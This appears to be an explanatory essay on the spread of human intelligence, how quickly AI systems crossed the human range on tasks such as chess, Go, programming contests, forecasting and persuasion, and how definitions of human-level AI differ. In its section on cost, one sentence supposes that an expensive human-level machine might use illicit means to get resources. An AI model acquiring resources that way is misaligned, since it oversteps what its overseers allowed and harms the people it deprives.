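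Brain size predicts intelligence poorly. The first study to use magnetic resonance scans found a correlation of 0.51 with IQ, but later ones mostly found much less. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to analyse them, so the paper compared the results of a great many combinations of these choices. Its main estimate was 0.24, and even the most extreme choices gave correlations between 0.10 and 0.37. Cox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.276 in a single large sample, where differences between studies couldn't distort the result. Correlations of 0.24 and 0.276 mean that brain volume accounts for about 6 to 8% of the variance in test scores.

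Brain volume does not cause even that much of the variation in any simple way. Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger than women's, so a correlation of 0.276 would predict that men score about six IQ points higher. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) notes that the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate for size. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) attributes the link between volume and intelligence largely to genes and to the surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, more than to its thickness. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of the brain's grey and white matter, but these together accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in intelligence in middle-aged people and 13.6% in older ones.

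Using an earlier estimate of about a third for the correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace calculated that doubling a brain's size, a gain of about seven SDs, would raise intelligence by roughly two SDs. Forecasters have since used this kind of calculation for AI. But it fails to explain the gap between chimpanzees and people. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, or 12 SDs below the human average, which with a correlation of 0.24 would predict an IQ of about 57. Most people with an IQ of 57 can hold a conversation, and no chimpanzee can. So either size matters far more between species than among people, or our ancestors' brains changed in other important ways as they grew.

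### Common and rare variants

Genes account for much of the difference in intelligence between people. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that goes with genetic differences. Studies of twins and siblings put it at about 0.6 to 0.8 for general intelligence, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2026). Heritability describes only differences between people, so a trait can depend on genes and still have a heritability of zero. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of having two legs.

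Geneticists have searched for the variants responsible by comparing the genomes and test scores of large numbers of people. The largest such study of intelligence covered 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome where common variants are associated with higher or lower scores. All the common variants together, including those whose effects are too small to detect individually, accounted for 19% of the variance in scores. Studies that also use years of education as a stand-in for ability have found nearly 4,000 regions, according to *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (2023), each with a small effect.

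That leaves a large gap between 19% and the 60 to 80% estimated from twins. Twin studies may overstate the influence of genes, and the short tests used in the big genetic studies are imprecise, which biases the 19% estimate downward. Some of the gap may also come from rare variants, which studies of common variants leave out.

If mutational load explains some of the differences in intelligence, we would expect rare variants to contribute, because selection keeps the most harmful variants rare and only those that do very little damage can become common. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Among 76,783 people without schizophrenia, rare variants that cut a protein short or probably damaged it were associated with lower cognitive scores when they were in genes that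 people can't easily do without. This association shows that such damage matters, but not how much of the human range it explains.

### A hundred standard deviations

Alexander reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu used the common variants to calculate that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence.

Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each has the same small effect, and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each one. The number of better versions a person has then varies like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000, and the standard deviation (SD) is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Somebody with all 10,000 better versions would be 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 SDs above average.

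On the same assumptions, a person six SDs above average, who would be among the most intelligent in the world, has 5,300 of the better versions and 4,700 of the worse ones. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* suggests that the brightest people are those who can use the full capacity of their brains. That conflicts with Hsu's account, in which nobody has ever come close to having only the better versions.

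Alexander thought the result was obviously absurd, and compared it to a food supplement so good that it makes you five light years tall. He put the IQ at "1000 or so", but 100 SDs above the mean would be 1,600. Neither number means much, since there is no population in which to rank someone with such a score.

The calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up. Geneticists measure each variant's effect in ordinary people, most of whom have close to half of the better versions, and nobody has observed a person with 6,000 of them, let alone 10,000. Two variants that each speed up the same process may do no more together than either does alone. Many variants also affect several traits, so the better version for intelligence may be worse for something else. The 100 SDs also refer only to the genetic part of intelligence. If common variants account for 19% of the variance in scores, one SD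 of that part equals about 0.44 SDs of intelligence (the square root of 0.19), so the total is about 44 SDs of intelligence.

Evolution offers some support for Hsu's argument. According to the answer under *Why so much variance in human intelligence?* that put humans 12 SDs from chimpanzees, selection can build up gaps much larger than the variation within a species, and body weights show this even more plainly. But evolution involved new mutations over millions of years, whereas Hsu's calculation covers only new combinations of variants that people already carry.

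### What would favour easy or hard improvement

If rare damage explained most of the human range, the ablest people would be those with the fewest serious faults. We would learn little about how to build something better than an intact brain, and might need a new design. If the effects of thousands of common variants kept adding up beyond the level of the ablest people alive, as Hsu supposes, intelligence could go well beyond the human range without a new design. Someone would still have to find those thousands of changes, each worth about a fiftieth of an SD on his assumptions.

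No known common genetic variant makes people much cleverer. This is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to improve than it may seem, because selection would have spread a variant with a large benefit and no serious drawback until everybody had it. The variant would then no longer contribute to differences between people.

According to AI Impacts, two findings would support the view that intelligence is easy to improve. If human intelligence has been rising quickly because of new brain structures, that would suggest better designs aren't hard to find. If people become substantially cleverer when their brains spend more energy on thinking, that would suggest simply enlarging a mind brings large gains.

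Human evolution offers some support for the second. Alexander pointed out that if humans really are far above chimpanzees, the gap evolved in a short time. He compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. He also noted that this didn't match AI as he knew it in 2017, when every improvement to a chess program took a lot of work. And the time was short only by evolutionary standards, since several million years allowed a few hundred thousand generations of natural selection.

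## How long machines took to pass through the human range

On several tasks, engineers have already taken machines from the level of a weak human to that of the best. The biology of human differences doesn't show how much work that takes, so the history of AI is more direct evidence. When engineers built a separate program for each task, it usually took decades. Since 2022, general-purpose models have gone from the middle of the human range to near the top in a year or two on several tasks.

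### One program for each task

AI Impacts published most of these estimates in 2020, with a page for each task. The poker estimate comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that took its question from AI Impacts.

| Task | Enters the human range | Reaches the top | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 (1961 at the latest): a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38, at least 33 |
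| Chess | 1957: a program plays at a rating of about 800 | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program is slightly worse than specialists | 2016: a program is level with eight specialists | About 20 |
| Poker (limit hold 'em) | 1997: a program plays better than average | 2015: a program that nobody can beat | 18 |
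| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998: programs beat people new to the game | 2018: a program beats a strong professional 5–0 | About 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: a program beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |

Most of these dates would change if someone chose a different beginner or a different champion. The chess rating for 1957 comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 around 1950. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka had a higher rating than any human has ever reached. So chess took between 40 and 56 years, depending on which dates are used.

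The evidence for draughts is even weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) infers that Arthur Samuel's program played at least as well as a beginner in 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw it. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever winning a match against Marion Tinsley, the best player in the world, who fell ill and withdrew after six draws. In poker, the program Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008, and counting that win as the end of the human range would shorten the crossing from 18 years to 11.

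The three-year figure for ImageNet is based on six people. In this contest, a program gets five guesses at what is in a photograph. The "untrained people" in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were five people at or known to the project, who got between 74% and 89% of the photographs right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with about 85%, but scored below the best of the five. The "trained person" was one annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same annotator as an average human and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program made half as many errors. Hardly anyone practises naming ImageNet photographs, so nobody knows how well the best people could do.

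Whether machines or specialists are better at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, depends on which mistakes matter more. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, reports that the average specialist finds 82% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. The 1996 program found more cases, 88.4%, but cleared only 83.5% of healthy patients. At one setting, Google's 2016 program found 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy patients. Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, although these two programs are twenty years apart. The 1996 program was already just below expert level, so the period between them doesn't cover the whole human range.

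*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures progress only up to a high professional level, because beating one professional once doesn't make a program superhuman. The result also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person physically can.

### Slow over decades, fast over months

Go is the best case for both sides of the argument over whether AI crosses the human range gradually or suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and took another thirty years to reach the top. But the last part of that climb was quick. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. That October, a new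 version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

Go programs climbed slowly through the amateur ranks from the 1980s. Most professionals had little reason to care until a program could beat one of them, and nineteen months after that, a program beat the best human player. The ranking system exaggerates this change in pace a little. Grace notes that the top ranks seem closer together than the lower ones, so the same gain in strength takes a program past more of them. The bigger cause is probably that AlphaGo used a new method, neural networks that learn which moves look promising, and far more computing power than earlier Go programs.

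Chess had no such jump. The best program gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, on the rating list that AI Impacts uses. Ratings from games between programs are only loosely comparable with human ones, but these figures show no sign that progress sped up or slowed down as programs passed the best humans.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tested whether AlexNet, often remembered as a sudden breakthrough, brought more than ten years of progress at once, and found that it didn't. The best error rate had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%. That is four or five years of progress at the earlier pace, which would still have seemed sudden to a researcher who needed two more years to catch up. But the earlier pace is calculated from only two contests, so this estimate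 is unreliable.

### General-purpose models since 2022

Machines' best-documented recent passage through the human range was in programming contests. The website Codeforces gives its users ratings similar to Elo ratings. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI ran its models on past contest problems under contest conditions and estimated the ratings they would have earned. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got 808. o1-preview, released that September, got 1258, and an early version of o3, announced in December, got 2724. OpenAI placed these ratings at the 11th, 62nd and 99.8th percentiles of Codeforces competitors. The models gained about 1,900 points in seven months, whereas chess programs had taken 49 years to gain about 2,100.

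*CodeElo* (2025) puts the median Codeforces rating at a little under 1,100, which would place GPT-4o at the 31st percentile instead of the 11th. On either estimate, o1-preview was the first of the three models to score above the median. Specialised systems had reached that level earlier. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a roughly median competitor in early 2022, and its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. o3 came nearly three years after AlphaCode.

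OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models nearly matched the best humans at competitive programming. In September 2025 it reported that its models had solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven. The finalists are among the best student programmers in the world, and everyone who competes on Codeforces, a programming contest site, is far better at programming than the average adult.

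In mathematics, two specialised programs from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, which put them in about the top quarter of contestants. They took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept to the time limit and each scored 35 out of 42. This was gold-medal standard and put them in about the top tenth, though five contestants got full marks.

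The Olympiad can't show much beyond that, because some seventeen-year-olds can solve its hardest problems. In November 2026 TheZvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This account is second-hand and leaves open how much of the work Alpoge did. If the proof stands, a model working with a mathematician has solved a problem that no mathematician had solved alone.

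The middle and top of the human range are clearer in forecasting. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of predictions about future events, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave probabilities for a set of questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

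*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the public's median forecast beat every language model in the autumn of 2024 but ranked 22nd a year later. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4 scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower scores are better. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' scores and projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from three companies whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

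*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this, partly because the human forecasts date from 2024. It also objects that AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices, which the test supplies for many questions. GPT-4.5 had done little more than copy them on those questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had beaten the prices they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. On these questions, then, the test may not show whether the AI systems or the superforecasters are better.

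*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had claimed parity months earlier, but its test used questions from 2024 whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such tests because information about the outcome easily leaks into them.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids these problems by giving professional forecasters and programs the same live questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led the ten best programs by an average of 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still finished above every program. ForecastBench scores improved steadily over the same years, while on Metaculus the programs fell further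 behind for several quarters and then nearly caught up within a year.

In September 2026, a program also won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions cover only four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

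The gap between human and machine is largest in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text chat about a policy moved people's agreement with it on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners' agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI models averaged 13.9 in the first two of the four studies. The best individual human, a debater who had practised against the AI, had an estimated effect of 9.9.

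In another of the studies, each person could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence. Five to ten months after the chats about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

| Task | People compared | Past the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
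| Programming contests | Codeforces users, then student teams at the ICPC finals | September 2024 (general models) | September 2025, ahead of every team |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Contestants | July 2024 (specialised programs) | July 2025, in the top tenth |
| Forecasting | 500 members of the public, then 39 superforecasters | Between autumn 2024 and October 2025 | July 2026, level |
| Persuasion by text | 132 members of the public, then 56 elite debaters | By early 2026 | By early 2026, well ahead |

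The persuasion studies did not include earlier models, so they don't show when AI passed the average person. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that early systems were about as persuasive as people on average, so AI may have started to pass the average person several years before these studies.

### Why the newer crossings were shorter

Most of the older crossings are measured from beginner level and the newer ones from the median, which makes the newer ones look shorter than they should. Poker is a fairer comparison because it is measured from slightly above the average player. The poker crossing took between eleven and eighteen years. Programming took one to four, depending on whether AlphaCode is counted. So crossings do seem to have become shorter, although ImageNet suggests this began before general-purpose models existed.

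Faster growth in spending is an obvious explanation for shorter crossings. Suppose passing through the human range takes a thousandfold increase in computing power. Developers who double the computing power they use every two years need about twenty years, while those who quadruple it every year need five. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1. Developers can also raise a system's rank by spending more when it takes the test. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for schoolchildren, OpenAI's specialised system scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem instead of the permitted 50, it scored 362, just enough for gold.

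Jeffrey Liang won the Metaculus Cup with a program he built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win is still consistent with this explanation, because he built the program on language models that other companies had spent enormous sums to develop. Spending on those models shortens the time it takes to pass through the human range for everybody who builds on them.

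Language models also learn from human writing, so they start with much of what people know. This helps to explain how they reach the lower part of the human range so quickly, but it explains less well how they get past the middle. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of human code and was still a weak competitor. OpenAI attributes most of the later gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and adjusts to what works. The AlphaGo version of October 2017 had learnt only by playing against itself.

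Progress on one task also carries over to others. OpenAI's specialised system for the Informatics Olympiad used a hand-designed selection method. o3 scored 396 on the same problems without such a method, using the normal 50 submissions. It was also much better than o1 at repairing faults in real software. Transfer would explain why several crossings ended within about a year of each other, which would be unlikely if each depended on separate research. The weaker results on conditional forecasts show that progress doesn't carry over even to every closely related task.

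Selection probably accounts for part of the pattern too. General-purpose models have existed for only a few years, so the second table can include only tasks on which they crossed the human range quickly. Those tasks also have short answers that are easy to mark, which makes them suitable for both reinforcement learning and contests.

But people picked some of these tasks before anyone knew how quickly machines would pass through the human range. ForecastBench chose its human groups in 2024, when the public was still ahead of every model, and published its projection nine months before the models drew level. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to the gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. If selection fully explained the speed of progress, machines should have taken longer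 on tasks chosen in advance.

### Tasks that are taking longer

Handling objects is the clearest example. Robot arms have worked in factories since 1961 and easily beat people at jobs such as repeating the same weld, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below humans at general dexterity. That rating is a few years old and robots have improved since, so it may be out of date. Even so, engineers have spent sixty years on a skill that small children pick up without lessons.

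Driving has taken at least twenty years. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by the American military. In 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo reports that its cars now have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The cars may have passed the average driver in the areas the company has chosen and mapped, but they drive only there, while a licensed human can drive a rented car through an unfamiliar country.

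A machine can also outperform people on a test long before it outperforms them at the job. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people were still better than programs at recognising objects in practical use, nine years after a program beat the trained annotator on ImageNet. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs for detecting diabetic eye disease, using more than 300,000 images from American veterans. The programs found between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

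*AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that machines took at least 47 years from the first attempt at summarising texts to reach a beginner's level, and another 14 to reach an average human's. In the November 2026 newsletter that reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, TheZvi called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

### The two drawings again

In Alexander's illustration of the crowded line, AI passes from an ordinary person to Einstein in a day. No crossing in either table was nearly that fast. Even o3's rise took seven months, and it covered only part of the human range, from above the least able Codeforces users to below the best. The older crossings are much closer to the even line, where AI takes a decade to get from one of those people to the other. The newer ones fall in between. A government that waited for AI to match the average forecaster before preparing for AI that matches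 the best would have had less than two years.

The older cases also allow a rough test of AI Impacts' claim that the human range is large compared with the range below it. Chess and StarCraft programs could play like beginners almost as soon as they were written, draughts programs needed about four years, and Go programs took less than 19. In each of these games, machines then took much longer to pass through the human range than they had taken to reach it. With photographs, they took at least 14 years to reach the human range and three to pass through it. This fits Alexander's suggestion that people play board games on mental hardware built for something else. Even a weak human's vision, by contrast, is the product of very long evolution. The comparison depends on the starting date, however, and leaves out the work of inventing a computer that could play chess at all.

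Crossings also get shorter when developers put in more effort each year, so the newer dates don't show that crossing the human range takes little development effort. We would need to know how much total effort each crossing took, but AI Impacts' case studies record only the dates.

Persuasion gives the strongest support for a narrow human range in performance. The best individual scored 5.2 points above the average member of the public, and the AI scored another 4 points higher. (The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards their group's average, so the true human range is probably somewhat wider.) But the AI's messages were more than five times as long as the debaters', and it answered in under a second, while they took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI may have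 led because it made far more factual claims in each conversation (about 37, against four or five for the coached debaters), rather than because it argued better than the best humans.

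## What the term "human-level AI" leaves open

The persuasion studies show that whether a machine beats the best humans at even one task can depend on the conditions of the contest. The term "human-level AI" covers many tasks and leaves more conditions unstated, so two people can argue about when it will arrive while meaning different things by it.

### Which tasks and which people

AI Impacts (2014) describes human-level AI as AI that can do approximately everything a human can do. People who use the term usually don't care whether the AI looks like a human. They often have in mind the skills employers pay for, or a narrower set, such as those needed for AI research.

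Requiring a machine to match humans at everything is too strict, even if we count only paid work. Some restaurant customers might always prefer a human waiter, but AI Impacts thinks this would make little difference to anything, so the definition shouldn't depend on it. Counting any machine whose product people buy instead of a human's would be too lenient, because many existing machines would qualify. If machines replaced all hairdressers by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, it would be unclear whether the machines had reached human level at cutting hair.

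The choice of which people to compare the AI with matters at least as much. An AI that matched only the weakest quarter of adults would be useless for many office jobs. Matching the median adult could mean having the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a real person who is average overall, or it could mean reaching the median on every task.

The second is harder, because each person is better at some things than others. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be at or above the median in all ten. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it shrinks as more abilities are added.

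If "human-level" means matching the people who do each task for a living, no human meets the standard, since the median surgeon, the median tax lawyer and the median translator of Finnish are different people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher standard for full artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. It acknowledges that no individual human has this kind of intelligence and that only a large group of experts would have it collectively.

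### Why "at least human" means far above human

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that any human-level AI built at the time would have been much better than people at arithmetic. Machines acquire skills at different times, so by the time they have the last human skill, they have had years to improve at the others. A machine that is at least as good as us at everything would therefore usually seem extremely superhuman, even though "human-level" suggests one that competes with us as an equal.

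How superhuman AI is by the time it reaches the human median in every skill depends on how long it takes to pass through the human range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten skills and AI reaches the median in a new one every two years, so it reaches the median in the tenth eighteen years after the first. If AI takes six years to get from the median to the best human in each skill, it will by then have matched or passed the best human in seven skills. If it takes twenty years, it will not yet have matched the best human in any. So "human-level" is a more misleading term if AI crosses the human range quickly.

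One could instead call an AI human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. AI Impacts is wary of this definition because a company may already pay more for a machine than for an employee. By that standard, a microscope might count as superhuman, yet nobody worries that microscopes will shape the future. But AI Impacts also warns that the predicted effects of human-level AI may occur before any AI is at least as good as a human at everything. For instance, an AI that can do research could speed up the development of its successors even if it can't write a good novel.

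### At any cost, or at human cost

Some people use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that can do what a person does, whatever it costs to run, while others also require that it cost no more than a person. An AI that does one person's work for $10 billion a year is human-level only in the first sense.

AI Impacts explains that "human-level at any cost" and "human-level at human cost" matter for different questions. A machine that matched human abilities but cost far more than human workers would still alarm people, and it might use illicit means to get resources. But no employer would replace staff with it, so it wouldn't transform the labour market. It also wouldn't speed up AI research much, because a laboratory could hire thousands of researchers for the same money.

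AI that matches a person regardless of cost may arrive years before AI that does so at human cost, though Grace noted that people often imagine the two arriving together. If the cost halves every year, an AI that starts at 1,000 times the human cost takes about ten years to match it, and one that starts at ten times takes a little over three. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much as a human, which suggests a short wait, but it didn't put much weight on this because an early system might be much slower than a person.

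In July 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a way to measure the cost condition. It defines an AI agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem as the budget at which the agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the humans below that budget and worse above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors, and another AI's estimates of the effort behind past entries, to work out that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then let six AI models work on the problem alone, each with up to $10,000 to spend on running the model and experiments.

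Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, about $3,300. People would have made training about 1.3% faster for that amount and about 4% faster for $10,000, while the model's final program was only about 1.5% faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models made no real progress.

On this problem, an AI that costs as much as a human can be human-level on a small job but not on a large one. Running it twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only some of the apples and so find little on a second visit to the same tree.

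The estimate depends heavily on the price of human work. If people needed only $1,000 to make training 1% faster, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, slightly below GPT-5.5's $160. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The hourly wage METR uses is roughly what a junior AI researcher earns, so the cost condition also requires choosing which person to compare the AI with. An AI that costs less than a researcher earning $300,000 a year may still cost more than a clerk.

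Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement, and rejected others as too fragile. METR tested only agents working alone, and people who use AI may do better than either agents or people alone. If agents one day do as well as people at every budget, there will be no expenditure horizon to measure, and by many definitions AI research will be automated.

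Availability is a practical condition too, along with price. AI Impacts asks whether a human-level AI must already exist, and whether people must be able to buy it and in what quantity. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it gives only a small group of vetted users access to the model's most dangerous hacking abilities, so these abilities exist but most people who might pay for them can't get them.

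### Where the definitions put the bar

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The upper half of the range of human intelligence lies between the machines in these two descriptions.

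The name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came later. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it in the early 2000s to a group of researchers looking for a book title. They wanted to distinguish machines with general abilities from the chess programs and spam filters that people were by then calling AI. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997. Many people now use AGI to mean human-level AI.

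Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Taken literally, this is a low bar, since a typical human can't perform surgery or fly an airliner. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, which is a much higher bar.

AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Few other definitions include a cost condition.

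In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated the chatbots of the time as "emerging". The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a "competent" AGI is well above the median adult.

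Legg now separates two kinds of AGI. In a December 2025 podcast, he described minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and full AGI as one that can also do what the most extraordinary people have done, such as inventing new theories in physics. He expected AI to take some years to get from minimal to full AGI, and so to cross the upper part of the human range.

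In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard for human-level AI. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total measures how many of the abilities an AI has, but can't be used to predict how soon it will get the rest, because the missing ones may be the hardest to build.

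In its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute uses one of the most demanding definitions of human-level AI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's Charter, as Business Standard quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans.

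The table arranges these definitions roughly from the lowest bar to the highest.

| Definition | People it refers to | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky (as quoted) | An average person | General intelligence |
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person | Cognitive things people can typically do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities |
| Müller and Bostrom | A "typical human" | Most professions |
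| Morris and colleagues, "competent" | The median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task |
| Legg's full AGI | The most extraordinary people | All of human cognition |
| Good | Anyone, by a wide margin | All intellectual activities |

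The order of the definitions in the middle is debatable, because a definition can be strict about which people a machine must match but lenient about how many tasks it must do. A machine that outperforms the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but can't do a nurse's job might meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter but not AI Impacts' definition.

### How the wording moves forecasts

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was instead about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116.

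The newest round of the survey, published in September 2026, has the same kind of gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the models in the current dispute existed. About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the surveyors think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

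Under the survey's definitions, an occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which doesn't depend on deployment.

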